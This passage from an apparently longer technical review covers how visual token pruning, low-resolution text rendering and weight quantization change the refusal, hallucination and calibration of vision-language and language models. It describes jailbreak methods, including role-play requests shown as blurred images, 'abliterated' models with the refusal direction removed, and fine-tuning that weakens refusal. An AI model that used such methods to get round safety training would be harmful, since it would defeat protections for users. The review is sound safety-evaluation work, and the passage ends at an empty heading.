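The gains on FigStep, from 43.0% to 96.6%, and on MM-SafetyBench, from 64.8% to 96.5%, are more surprising. Those attacks use no gradients, so blocking gradients can't explain the improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the codebook blurs the harmful content, but they also retrained the model. They list Llama-2-7B as its language model and Vicuna-7B as LLaVA-1.5's, so the text-side refusal training may differ. They also added a detector that assigns the whole image to one of 128 categories and refuses at once if that category is associated with toxic pictures. The detector raised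 the refusal of plainly toxic images from 1.0% to 75.9% and wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless images. Without results for a version that adds only the codebook, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to discretization.

Q-MLLM is slightly slower than LLaVA-1.5, at 1.18 seconds per query against 1.13, so it isn't an efficiency technique. But it shows that discarding visual detail can coincide with much better safety scores when the model is trained without that detail. The score on POPE, which tests whether a model correctly reports which objects are present, dropped from about 83 to 79.

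### Legibility and newer models

The pruning comparisons cover models released between 2023 and early 2025. Somewhat newer models have been tested with a related way of saving tokens, which renders long text as an image because a page of small print can take fewer tokens as an image than as text. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) examined how safety changes as the rendering gets coarser.

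The researchers wrapped 770 harmful requests in a role-play jailbreak, rendered each at nine resolutions from 15 to 300 dots per inch, and gave the images to ten models. Three language models judged the replies, and a person decided the 4% of cases where the judges disagreed. Attacks worked best at intermediate resolutions. At 30 dots per inch or less, the models couldn't read the request and almost no attack worked. At 200 or more, they read it well and attack success was low again. In between, they could mostly still read it but refused far less often. Attack success rose from 35% with clear images to 67% with degraded ones for Qwen3-VL-235B, and from 5% to 47% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack when it was typed as text but failed on 43% when they were shown as blurry images.

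Those last figures use the resolution at which each model did worst, which Song and colleagues identified after seeing the results, so they apply to an attacker who can try different resolutions. Degradation had a much smaller effect without the role-play wrapper, raising attack success only from 3% to 12% on Qwen3-VL and from 4% to 9% on Doubao.

To separate the effect of image quality from that of token count, Song and colleagues padded the degraded images with empty space until they used as many tokens as the clear ones, about eight times more for Qwen3-VL. Attack success stayed at 69%, so the problem came from the coarse image rather than the smaller token budget. This agrees with the random pruning results for LLaVA-1.5.

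Their explanation is "cognitive overload", the idea that deciphering the text uses up resources the model needs for judging it. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful text from the model's internal state at each layer. The classifiers detected the harm in early layers when images were clear, but only in deeper layers when images were degraded. This delay doesn't show that the model ran short of resources. Safety training may simply include few blurry requests. Their remedy works under either explanation. When a prompt told Qwen3-VL to transcribe the image, judge the transcript and only then respond, attack success fell from 67% to 4%, though replies were about twice as long.

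*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports similar evidence for the open-weight models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Refusal in these models depended mainly on how much harmful text they could read in the image, and much less on what the picture showed. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 42% of harmful images and 60% of images with harmful text written in them. The effect of pruning on such models therefore probably depends on how legible it leaves the text. Clear text would still trigger refusal, while unreadable text would make the attack fail too. The danger would be in the range between, where the model can still make out the request but no longer refuses it as it would if the text were clear. Nobody has yet mapped that range for token pruning as Song and colleagues did for resolution, and the 50%, 75% and 90% settings common in pruning papers could fall on different sides of it.

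Wang et al. and Gu et al. tested only still images. Video models compress their input much more, and the evidence on them concerns missed harmful content rather than jailbreaks. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of these models sample a small fixed number of frames, often 16 or 32, and then average neighboring visual tokens. Harmful material that appears briefly or in a corner of the frame can be lost before it reaches the language model. A moderator who relied on the model's summary would then miss the material, and a test of refusals would not reveal the problem because the language model never received the material.

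## Benchmark comparisons: hallucination and confidence in compressed vision-language models

Papers on compression often include a hallucination test among their accuracy scores. Fewer test confidence, meaning whether the probability a model assigns to its answer indicates how likely the answer is to be right. This matters when software acts on confident answers and passes doubtful ones to a person. Researchers have run both kinds of test directly on vision-language models, mostly open-weight ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

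### How the tests score errors

CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a description with the objects known to be in the image. CHAIR-i is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. If a description of the cupboard under a sink mentions ten objects, and two of them, a bucket and a bottle of bleach, aren't in the photograph, CHAIR-i is 20%. CHAIR-s is the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. A model can lower both scores by mentioning fewer objects, since a description that mentions only a pipe that is in the photograph scores 0%.

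POPE consists of 9,000 yes/no questions such as "Is there a bus in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. Answering "yes" when the object is absent is a hallucination in the strict sense, but answering "no" when it is present lowers accuracy by the same amount. A model that always answers "no" therefore scores 50% without ever hallucinating.

HallusionBench contains 1,129 human-written questions about visual illusions and about images that can lead a model to answer from memory. For example, if someone has edited a bar chart so that the smallest country has the tallest bar, the right answer is what the chart shows.

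Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% of them right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

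Coverage at a fixed risk is the share of questions that a model can answer, most confident first, while keeping the error rate among those answers within a limit. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 1%, a model has 30% coverage if its 300 most confident answers include three errors and answering any more would exceed the limit. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee good coverage. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it has no usable coverage at 1% risk.

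### Fewer false objects, or fewer objects

Gu and colleagues delete the visual tokens that the text attends to least. They tested this method for hallucination as well as jailbreaks, and the table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. Lower scores are better for CHAIR-s, and higher scores are better for the other two.

| Method | CHAIR-s | HallusionBench accuracy | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
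| None | 23.4% | 59.7% | 84.4% |
| FastV | 22.6% | 53.5% | 78.6% |
| PDrop | 16.9% | 56.5% | 80.1% |
| Average pooling | 20.3% | 59.1% | 82.2% |
| VTW | 14.6% | 43.5% | 65.4% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 15.4% | 60.5% | 85.0% |

All five methods reduced the share of descriptions with a false object (CHAIR-s), but the four established ones lost accuracy on both sets of questions. VTW, which removes the visual tokens partway through the language model, has the lowest CHAIR-s and by far the worst accuracy. A model that processes less of the image and therefore describes less of it would produce this pattern.

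Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, measured how many of the real objects a model mentioned, which CHAIR leaves out, as well as how many false ones. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs in detail using 64 of its 576 visual tokens. With methods that keep the most-attended tokens, the descriptions mentioned 15% to 34% fewer objects. The share of real objects mentioned fell from 77% to between 51% and 65%, while the false share of mentions barely changed, from 25% to 24%. At a constant false share, a model that mentions a third fewer objects also makes a third fewer false mentions, so CHAIR-s tends to improve even though each mention is no more reliable.

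The models' saying less doesn't explain all of these results. On LLaVA-OneVision, VTW raised CHAIR-s from 28.6% to 36.3%, so a model can also invent details it can't see. Gu and colleagues' own method improved all three measures on Qwen-2.5-VL. Its CHAIR-s result corresponds to a drop from 82 to 54 descriptions with a false object, out of 350, a larger drop than chance would easily produce.

Its gain on HallusionBench is much weaker evidence. The gain was 0.75 points, or about five questions, compared with 2.9 points on the validation data Gu and colleagues used to choose the layer and pruning ratio. With the layer fixed at 14, the gain was 0.3 points. On LLaVA-OneVision, HallusionBench accuracy fell by one point.

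The CHAIR-i figures are hard to interpret. The unpruned Qwen-2.5-VL scores 0.82%, but if 23.4% of its descriptions contain a false object, the average description would have to mention at least 28 objects to produce a score that low. The calculation probably uses a different denominator from the one in the definition.

### Hallucination treatments and ordinary accelerators

Researchers have also deleted visual tokens specifically to reduce hallucination. In a preliminary experiment, *SeeMe* (2026) pruned LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens starting at each layer from 10 to 17, keeping 50%, 25%, 10% or 5% of them. Pruning at layers 12 to 14 consistently beat the unpruned model's score of 1,492, while pruning earlier or later gave less stable results. With pruning at layer 10, the model scored 1,496 with half of the tokens and 1,325 with 5%.

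The score, out of 2,000, comes from the perception part of MME, a general benchmark of visual ability. The experiment shows that moderate pruning in the middle layers can improve answers slightly. The paper interprets this as hallucination falling until pruning removes too much information, but the experiment doesn't show that the model invents fewer objects.

On LLaVA-1.5, the finished SeeMe method deletes 95% of the visual tokens at layer 14, then adds 54 new ones made by merging similar tokens from the original image. POPE accuracy on one set of photographs rose from 85.2% to 86.1%. The method processed 9.2 images per second, compared with 9.1 for the unmodified model, so its purpose is accuracy rather than speed.

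*Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) combines deleting visual tokens with two other steps. The method first predicts a word from each visual token. Tokens that show a cat or a bottle tend to give words such as "cat" a high probability. Others spread their probability over meaningless fragments, and the method removes them. Next, it divides each word's probability by the probability the word would have without the informative visual tokens. If "person" has a probability of 0.5 either way, and "bottle" has 0.4 with those tokens and 0.1 without, the ratios are 1 and 4, so the method picks "bottle". Finally, it ends the description once the informative tokens stop influencing the words that should depend on them.

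Hu and colleagues report consistent improvements on POPE, CHAIR and MME. These results are for pruning combined with other techniques, so they can't be credited to pruning alone. Stopping early also lowers CHAIR scores partly by shortening the description.

Papers on ordinary acceleration methods occasionally report gains too. The method in *Stop Looking for Important Tokens in Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which removes near-duplicate tokens, beat the unpruned model on POPE. *FlowCut* (2025) reports individual cases where pruning corrected an answer, apparently by removing distracting tokens. Both papers suggest that pruning may reduce hallucination, but they leave the explanation to future work.

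### Losing the object in question

Tan and colleagues used object outlines, available for most of the POPE photographs, to calculate how much of each object survived pruning. Across seven pruning methods, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 4,557 answers after pruning had removed every image token of the queried object. It got 17% of these right, compared with 59% for the unpruned model on the same questions. Its average confidence was 0.82, compared with 0.80 before pruning. In one example, pruning kept 3% of the area of a bus that filled much of the picture, and the model answered with 96% confidence that there was no bus.

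On the questions where FastV had deleted the whole object, swapping up to eight kept tokens for tokens from the object raised accuracy from 5% to 65%, close to the unpruned model's 68%. Swapping in the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the image left accuracy at 5%. Because the total number of tokens stayed the same, this is strong evidence that losing the object's tokens caused the errors.

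Pruning can help or hurt depending on which image tokens it removes. Removing clutter leaves more attention for the relevant object, but if the object itself is removed, the language model has to answer from whatever remains, with no sign in the input that tokens are missing. With 64 tokens kept, FastV removed the whole object in 31% of the questions about objects that were present, compared with 1% to 7% for methods that avoid keeping redundant tokens. One of these methods, CDPruner, was one point more accurate on POPE than the unpruned model and cut its calibration error from 4.0 points to 0.7. FastV lost 16 points of accuracy and raised the calibration error to 21.4.

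It is difficult to tell redundant visual tokens from useful ones. In *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied "dead" tokens, which look nearly the same in every image and resemble no particular word. Protecting these tokens from pruning sometimes maintained or improved LLaVA-1.5's performance, which suggests they affect how the model uses its other tokens.

Attention in the early layers is also an unreliable guide to which tokens will matter later. In *Evading Visual Aphasia*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked tokens that received little attention at the point where FastV prunes but much more in later layers, after FastV would have deleted them. Their main example is a photograph of a large camel with a café sign at the edge reading "Daily Grind". Asked for the café's name, LLaVA-1.5 with FastV answered "The Camel Cafe". The unpruned model also answered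 wrongly, with "Caffe Vivo", so pruning changed the hallucination here instead of creating it.

The wording of the question probably determines what kind of error the model makes. A yes/no question or a request for a description lets the model leave the missing object out. A question about the name of a café presupposes that there is one, so the model guesses. An omission can be just as harmful as an invention, for example when someone asks which bottles are dangerous to mix and the model leaves one out.

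Errors made with high confidence are hard to correct afterward. Temperature scaling, a common remedy, adjusts all of a model's confidences with one formula. It cut FastV's calibration error on POPE from 21 points to 4. But FastV also lowered the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, from 80% without pruning to 67%. Temperature scaling didn't change that figure, because it can't change which answers the model is more confident about.

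Tan and colleagues then used confidence to decide when to prune. Their system answers each question with 11% of the visual tokens and, if confidence is low, answers again with all of them. They set the confidence threshold so that final answers should differ from the unpruned model's on at most 2% of questions on average. With a pruning method that covers the whole image, LLaVA-1.5-7B met this target on POPE while processing 36% as many input tokens as the unpruned model. With FastV, it had to process 105% as many, because the model was so confident in its errors that only a very high threshold caught enough of them. On GQA, a set of open-ended questions, even the best method required processing 72% as many tokens.

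FastV also had the highest calibration error on every other model that Tan and colleagues tested, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On that model, keeping 11% of the tokens entirely removed the queried object in 52% of the questions about objects that were present in the image. Average confidence on those questions was the same as when part of the object remained.

### When a hallucination benchmark is also a capability benchmark

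Ma and colleagues include POPE among seven general benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues include it among ten. Both also use MME as a general test, while *SeeMe* and Hu and colleagues use it as evidence about hallucination. An ordinary accuracy check may therefore already include hallucination, unlike refusal.

Developers may miss a problem in the check's results if they look only at an average. Across ten benchmarks, a 10-point drop on POPE lowers the average by only one point. The same compression can also appear to lower or raise POPE performance, depending on which score is used. Tan and colleagues found that FastV with 128 visual tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy from 87.0% to 77.8%. Ma and colleagues report that the POPE score rose from 93.8 to 96.6 for the same model, method and number of tokens.

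These results are compatible if the second score is precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Given 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones, a model might say "yes" to 80 of the present objects and 5 of the absent ones before pruning, for an accuracy of 87.5% and a precision of 94%. If pruning removes evidence and the model says "yes" to only 60 and 2, accuracy falls to 79% but precision rises to 97%. These figures are close to the published ones, and Tan and colleagues found that errors after pruning were mostly wrong "no" answers. In Ma and colleagues' table, the higher POPE score raises FastV's average from 95.8% to 96.8% of the original model's performance.

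Other benchmarks barely depend on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.8% of ScienceQA's illustrated questions correctly with the pictures and 58.9% without them, and no pruning method lowered its score by more than 1.4 points. A developer who tested a pruned model on ScienceQA would therefore learn almost nothing about the visual evidence it had lost. POPE accuracy, reported separately and with errors split into wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, would be much more informative. For free-form descriptions, *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) scores coverage separately from groundedness and unsupported content, which helps distinguish models that describe the image accurately from those that avoid errors by saying little.

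### Small shifts after weight quantization

Weight quantization keeps all the visual tokens, and its effects on hallucination have been much smaller. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit builds of Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B and Idefics3-8B with their 16-bit originals on the same questions. Five of the six builds stayed within 2 points of the original on MMStar, a general benchmark. Ten of the 36 comparisons across six tests showed a statistically significant change after correction for multiple testing, and nine of those ten were on hallucination tests.

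The 4-bit Idefics3 shows how average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Its accuracy rose by 0.4 points on MMStar and fell by 1.2 points on POPE. On POPE, 257 correct answers became wrong and 145 wrong answers became correct, so about 4.5% of the answers changed.

The direction of the change also varied by test. All three 4-bit builds improved by about 1 point on the existence questions in AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, but two of them got significantly worse on POPE, even though both tests are about which objects are present. A stronger tendency to answer "no" could explain this, since it helps with absent objects and hurts with present ones, but the published accuracies don't separate the two cases. Averaged over the five hallucination tests, no build's score changed by more than 0.43 points. This suggests that quantization redistributed errors rather than increasing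 hallucination overall.

Rehman and Shafique also collected free-form descriptions, but their 256-token limit cut off 88% of them. For Qwen3-VL, it cut off 79% with 16-bit weights and 73% with 4-bit weights, so quantization also changed how long the descriptions were. Comparing CHAIR scores would mix this difference in length with any difference in hallucination, and Rehman and Shafique rightly don't treat the results as a measure of hallucination.

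A compressed model's scores can shift even when its answers stay the same. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, found that 4-bit quantization changed only 265 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 9,000 POPE answers. They then measured how far quantization moved the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", as a fraction of how far the gap moved when every visual token was replaced by the same average token. For example, if the gap is 4 with the real image, −1 with the average tokens and 3.6 after quantization, the model has moved 0.4/5 = 8% of the way toward answering without the image.

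The average shift was 7.6% at 4 bits and 0.9% at 8 bits, and Qwen2.5-VL showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Saha and colleagues' checks don't support the conclusion that quantized models rely more on language and less on the picture. When they used a plain gray image as the replacement, the shift ranged from −4% to about zero. The answers that did change matched the average-token answers no more often than chance.

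Quantization may also occasionally improve a model. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization*, quantized one component of a vision-language model at a time and found that in some layers this lowered the model's error on sample captions. They argue that rounding can remove some overfitting. Their 3-bit LLaVA-OneVision scored 60.3% on VizWiz, a visual question-answering benchmark, compared with 58.7% at 16 bits. But it did worse on average over five benchmarks, none of which tests for hallucination.

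### Coverage falls faster than accuracy

The largest losses from quantization appear when a model has to be almost certain. Kurz and colleagues tested Idefics3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. They compared HQQ, a quantization method that needs no calibration data, with MBQ, which calibrates on sample inputs. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its complete answer. The last column instead uses the Selector, a separate confidence estimator described below.

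| Model | Build | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk, with Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 16-bit | 79.3% | 5.1 | 23.6% | 53.3% | 36.3% |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit HQQ | 77.2% | 6.1 | 16.3% | 48.3% | 30.3% |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit MBQ | 78.1% | 5.2 | 18.0% | 49.3% | 32.9% |
| Idefics3 | 3-bit HQQ | 64.0% | 7.9 | 0.1% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
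| Idefics3 | 3-bit MBQ | 71.2% | 3.9 | 7.2% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 16-bit | 83.0% | 3.5 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit HQQ | 82.2% | 4.0 | 39.5% | 68.1% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit MBQ | 82.5% | 3.7 | 41.1% | 69.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit HQQ | 80.1% | 9.1 | 21.2% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit MBQ | 81.2% | 4.6 | 37.7% | 65.2% | 40.8% |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed almost nothing. At 4 bits with HQQ, Idefics3 lost only 2.1 points of accuracy, but its coverage at 0.5% risk, the share of questions it can answer while keeping its error rate within 0.5%, fell from 14.2% to 7.2%. At 3 bits with HQQ, Qwen2-VL lost 2.9 points of accuracy, and its coverage at the same risk fell from 31.8% to 9.3%. The 3-bit Qwen2-VL was still more accurate than the 16-bit Idefics3 but had lower coverage at 0.5% risk.

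Kurz and colleagues call the degradation "proportional rather than catastrophic", which is a fair description at 5% risk but not at 0.5%. The 4-bit HQQ build of Idefics3 made 10% more errors than the original, and it lost 9% of its coverage at 5% risk and 49% at 0.5%. The 3-bit HQQ build of Qwen2-VL made 17% more errors, and it lost 17% of its coverage at 5% risk and 71% at 0.5%.

Coverage at strict risk limits is sensitive because so few errors are allowed. If a model answers 1,420 of 10,000 questions at 0.5% risk, only seven of its answers can be wrong, and a few more high-confidence mistakes would greatly reduce the number it can answer. This also makes the measurement noisier, and Kurz and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But coverage at 1% and 5% risk fell in the same builds, so the direction of the change isn't in doubt.

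An accuracy check could easily miss this loss of coverage. A developer who tolerates a 2-point drop in accuracy would approve the 4-bit MBQ build of Idefics3, which lost 1.2 points of accuracy but about a quarter of its coverage at 1% risk. Checking calibration error wouldn't reliably catch the loss either. The 3-bit MBQ build of Idefics3 had a lower calibration error than the original, although its accuracy had dropped by 8 points and its coverage at 1% risk by more than two thirds.

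MBQ, which uses sample inputs, avoided some of the coverage loss seen under HQQ, but the amount varied. For Qwen2-VL at 3 bits, coverage at 0.5% risk was 28.0% with MBQ, which avoided more than four fifths of the loss. For Idefics3 at 4 bits, MBQ avoided less than a quarter of the loss at 1% risk.

The Selector is a small neural network that Kurz and colleagues trained on labeled VQAv2 questions to predict whether an answer is correct. Its inputs are the image, the question, the model's internal state when it starts to answer, and the answer's probability. With the Selector, the 4-bit MBQ build of Idefics3 reached 24.1% coverage at 0.5% risk, compared with 27.6% for the original model with the Selector and 14.2% without it. The Selector helped the 3-bit HQQ build of Qwen2-VL much more, raising its coverage at that risk from 9.3% to 27.9%, but the 3-bit HQQ build of Idefics3 reached only 3.1%.

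Kurz and colleagues also mixed in questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to fool such models, and from VizWiz, which pairs questions with photographs, often poor ones, taken by blind people. Accuracy and coverage fell for both the original and quantized models, but more smoothly under MBQ than under HQQ. The Selector, trained only on VQAv2, delayed the collapse in coverage on the hardest mixtures but didn't prevent it.

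## Benchmark audits: refusal after weight quantization

Rounding a vision-language model's weights to 4 bits changes its hallucination scores only slightly. The main audits of refusal after quantization tested text-only models, and their results range from no change to the loss of most refusals.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested three language models with five compression methods on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. The 4-bit models were about as trustworthy as the originals, and some scored better on ethics and fairness, but trustworthiness dropped significantly at 3 bits. The researchers warned that ordinary task scores did not reveal this loss. Later audits examined refusal more closely, and some found that it weakened greatly at 4 bits.

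### The safest method depends on the model

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, applied four quantization methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had safety training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they describe as unaligned. AWQ rescales important weights before rounding them. QUIK leaves the most extreme groups of weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM replace small groups of weights with entries from a codebook, so they can go as low as 2 bits per weight.

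To get harder prompts than existing benchmarks offered, the researchers had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model would be to deflect each question in an older dataset. They kept the questions above 50% and removed unclear ones by hand, which left 1,067. Gemma 2 27B then judged the replies, agreeing with human raters 92% of the time. The table gives the share of replies it judged safe.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
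|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits did not reliably predict safety either, since the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama was about as safe as the 4-bit AWQ build and safer than the 4-bit QuIP# build.

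Five linguists also rated the replies of four Llama models. With 2-bit QuIP#, the share of safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points and gibberish or repetitive text by 5.6, so about half of the apparent safety loss was broken output rather than compliance with harmful requests.

One of the four was an "abliterated" Llama, a version without the internal refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Only 63.3% of its replies to the 1,067 prompts were safe. But it scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, the same as the original. So a model can lose much of its refusal behavior without any change in its SafetyBench score.

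### Rounding and retraining

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Three of the four methods it tests involve training as well as rounding. AQLM fine-tunes after rounding, LLM-QAT simulates rounding during training, and QLoRA trains small add-on matrices for the rounded model. The original Llama-2 answered 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with ten harmless training conversations, it answered 18.5% with AQLM, 16.9% with LLM-QAT and 42.3% with QLoRA. With training examples designed to make the model compliant or harmful, it answered 71% to 85%. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, was 6.65 before quantization and between 6.40 and 6.71 afterwards.

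Rounding can't explain most of this. With harmless data, the 8-bit builds' attack success rates (17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%) were almost the same as the 4-bit builds', although an 8-bit grid is about 18 times finer. Both the 8-bit and 4-bit builds received the additional training, and even slight fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) supports this reading. Models trained on their own replies lost little safety, while models trained on new content lost much more, although both went through the same process, including quantization.

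AWQ was the only method in the Q-resafe audit that involved no fine-tuning. Its attack success rate on Llama-2 was 42.4%, compared with 0.3% for the original model, but Chen and colleagues obtained the higher figure by changing how the model samples its words. With the same sampling settings, the 16-bit model's rate was 25.1%. Across six settings, 4-bit AWQ raised attack success by 5 to 17 points on Llama-2 and by 6 to 8 points on Gemma. The 8-bit AWQ builds did nearly as badly, which is hard to attribute to rounding.

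### Stable quality scores, missing refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized model's ordinary scores hold up. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. It uses six text-only models with 1 billion to about 7 billion parameters. These are two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, plus Phi-2 and Mistral 7B.

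Most of the builds use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. The GGUF builds range from Q8_0, at roughly 8 bits per weight, to Q2_K, at roughly 2. The other 11 builds are 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ, which rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Kadadekar compared each build with the 16-bit model or, where that was missing, the most precise build available.

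Each build answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. Two of the quality scores, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, compare the answer with a reference. ROUGE-L measures shared words in the same order, and BERTScore compares word meanings using another model's vectors. The third quality score measures coherence from sentence vectors. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, and the Q2_K build of Mistral narrowly missed it.

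| Model | Format | BERTScore change (points) | Refusal change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
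| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden dangers. Two more, both Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. By elimination, Kadadekar would have rejected all of the 11 except the two Qwen2.5-7B builds.

Refusal rates changed much less in the GGUF builds than in the AWQ and GPTQ builds. With Gemma 3 12B as the main judge, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points in the six Q4_K_M builds, which use about 4 bits. The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one Q4_K_M build and recommends safety tests for every format.

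### Why a pooled correlation misleads

The correlation between quality and refusal across many builds can mislead a developer who uses it to predict refusal, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Build | Quality | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 16-bit | 80 | 90% |
| Model A, 4-bit | 78 | 85% |
| Model A, 3-bit | 76 | 80% |
| Model B, 16-bit | 60 | 50% |
| Model B, 4-bit | 62 | 45% |
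| Model B, 3-bit | 64 | 40% |

Across all six builds, the correlation between quality and refusal is 0.96. But in model B, each step that improves quality lowers refusal, so the correlation within that model is −1. The pooled figure is high because model A is better than model B on both measures, so model B's developer can't use it to judge the effect of quantization.

Kadadekar correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each of the six models. For every pair, the sign of the correlation differed across models. For BERTScore and refusal, it was positive in three models and negative in three. This is a good reason not to use a pooled correlation to approve a new model.

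Mixed correlation signs are weak evidence that quality and refusal move in opposite directions in some models. If the two were unrelated, six signs would all agree by chance only once in 32 times, so nearly all of the 36 pairs would have mixed signs anyway. Each correlation is also based on only a few builds, most of which barely changed.

### How far the nine cases can be trusted

The refusal changes in the table of hidden dangers apparently come from a search for stock phrases, and the judge's labels give somewhat different results. The Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points by phrase search but at most 8.2 by the judge's labels, which is below the 10-point threshold. The largest losses are clear on either measure. The GPTQ build of the same model lost 68.2 points by phrase search and at most 51.4 by the judge's labels.

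Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 replies to check the first judge's labels. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of the replies, and none of the ten problem builds changed category. Both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes, and Kadadekar calls a human check the natural next step.

All the refusal changes in the table are multiples of 1/220, so each rate was evidently measured on 220 prompts. A loss of 12.3 points is 27 fewer refusals. With 45 comparisons, a loss of that size is much weaker evidence of a real change than a loss of 50 points or more.

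Rounding alone probably didn't cause the biggest losses. The two builds that lost the most refusals also gained about 8 points on BERTScore, and rounding errors don't normally improve answers that much. Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction inside the AWQ and GPTQ builds. In every case, its cosine similarity to the original model's direction was above 0.97 (1 means identical).

One possible cause is the software. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different programs from the GGUF builds, and the main 16-bit baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series. These programs can put different hidden text around a user's message, which can affect both refusal and answer style. Running the 16-bit model in each program would separate this effect from the effect of rounding the weights.

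Other audits also found much smaller effects for AWQ. Kharinaev and colleagues found that it lowered Mistral's share of safe replies by 1.7 points, while Kadadekar measured a 15.9-point drop in refusals for a Mistral model of the same size. Still, a developer who deploys one of Kadadekar's builds in the same software would get fewer refusals, whatever the cause.

Another weakness is that the quality scores measure text similarity rather than accuracy. "Water boils at 90 degrees" would get a high ROUGE-L score because it shares nearly all of its words with the correct answer. A developer who tests accuracy might notice damage that these scores miss. Kadadekar also ran two accuracy benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, but did not use them to define the hidden dangers. The study therefore shows that text-similarity scores can't replace a refusal test, but it is less conclusive about accuracy tests.

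Kadadekar also proposes a warning index based on how a build words its refusals. Builds that refuse less often also tend to give longer refusals with more varied openings. The index combines four such features. It flagged all ten problem builds and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low-risk.

Part of this success comes from Kadadekar choosing the features and the cutoff using the same 45 builds. A check that left out one build at a time recalculated the feature weights but kept the same features and cutoff. One feature alone, the share of refusals with a unique opening, caught nine of the ten. Computing the index also requires collecting replies to harmful prompts, which is most of the work of a refusal test.

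All six models are small by current standards. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) also reports that 4-bit rounding weakens refusal in small models meant for phones and other devices. Neither study shows what happens in models ten or a hundred times larger.

### Sampling temperature

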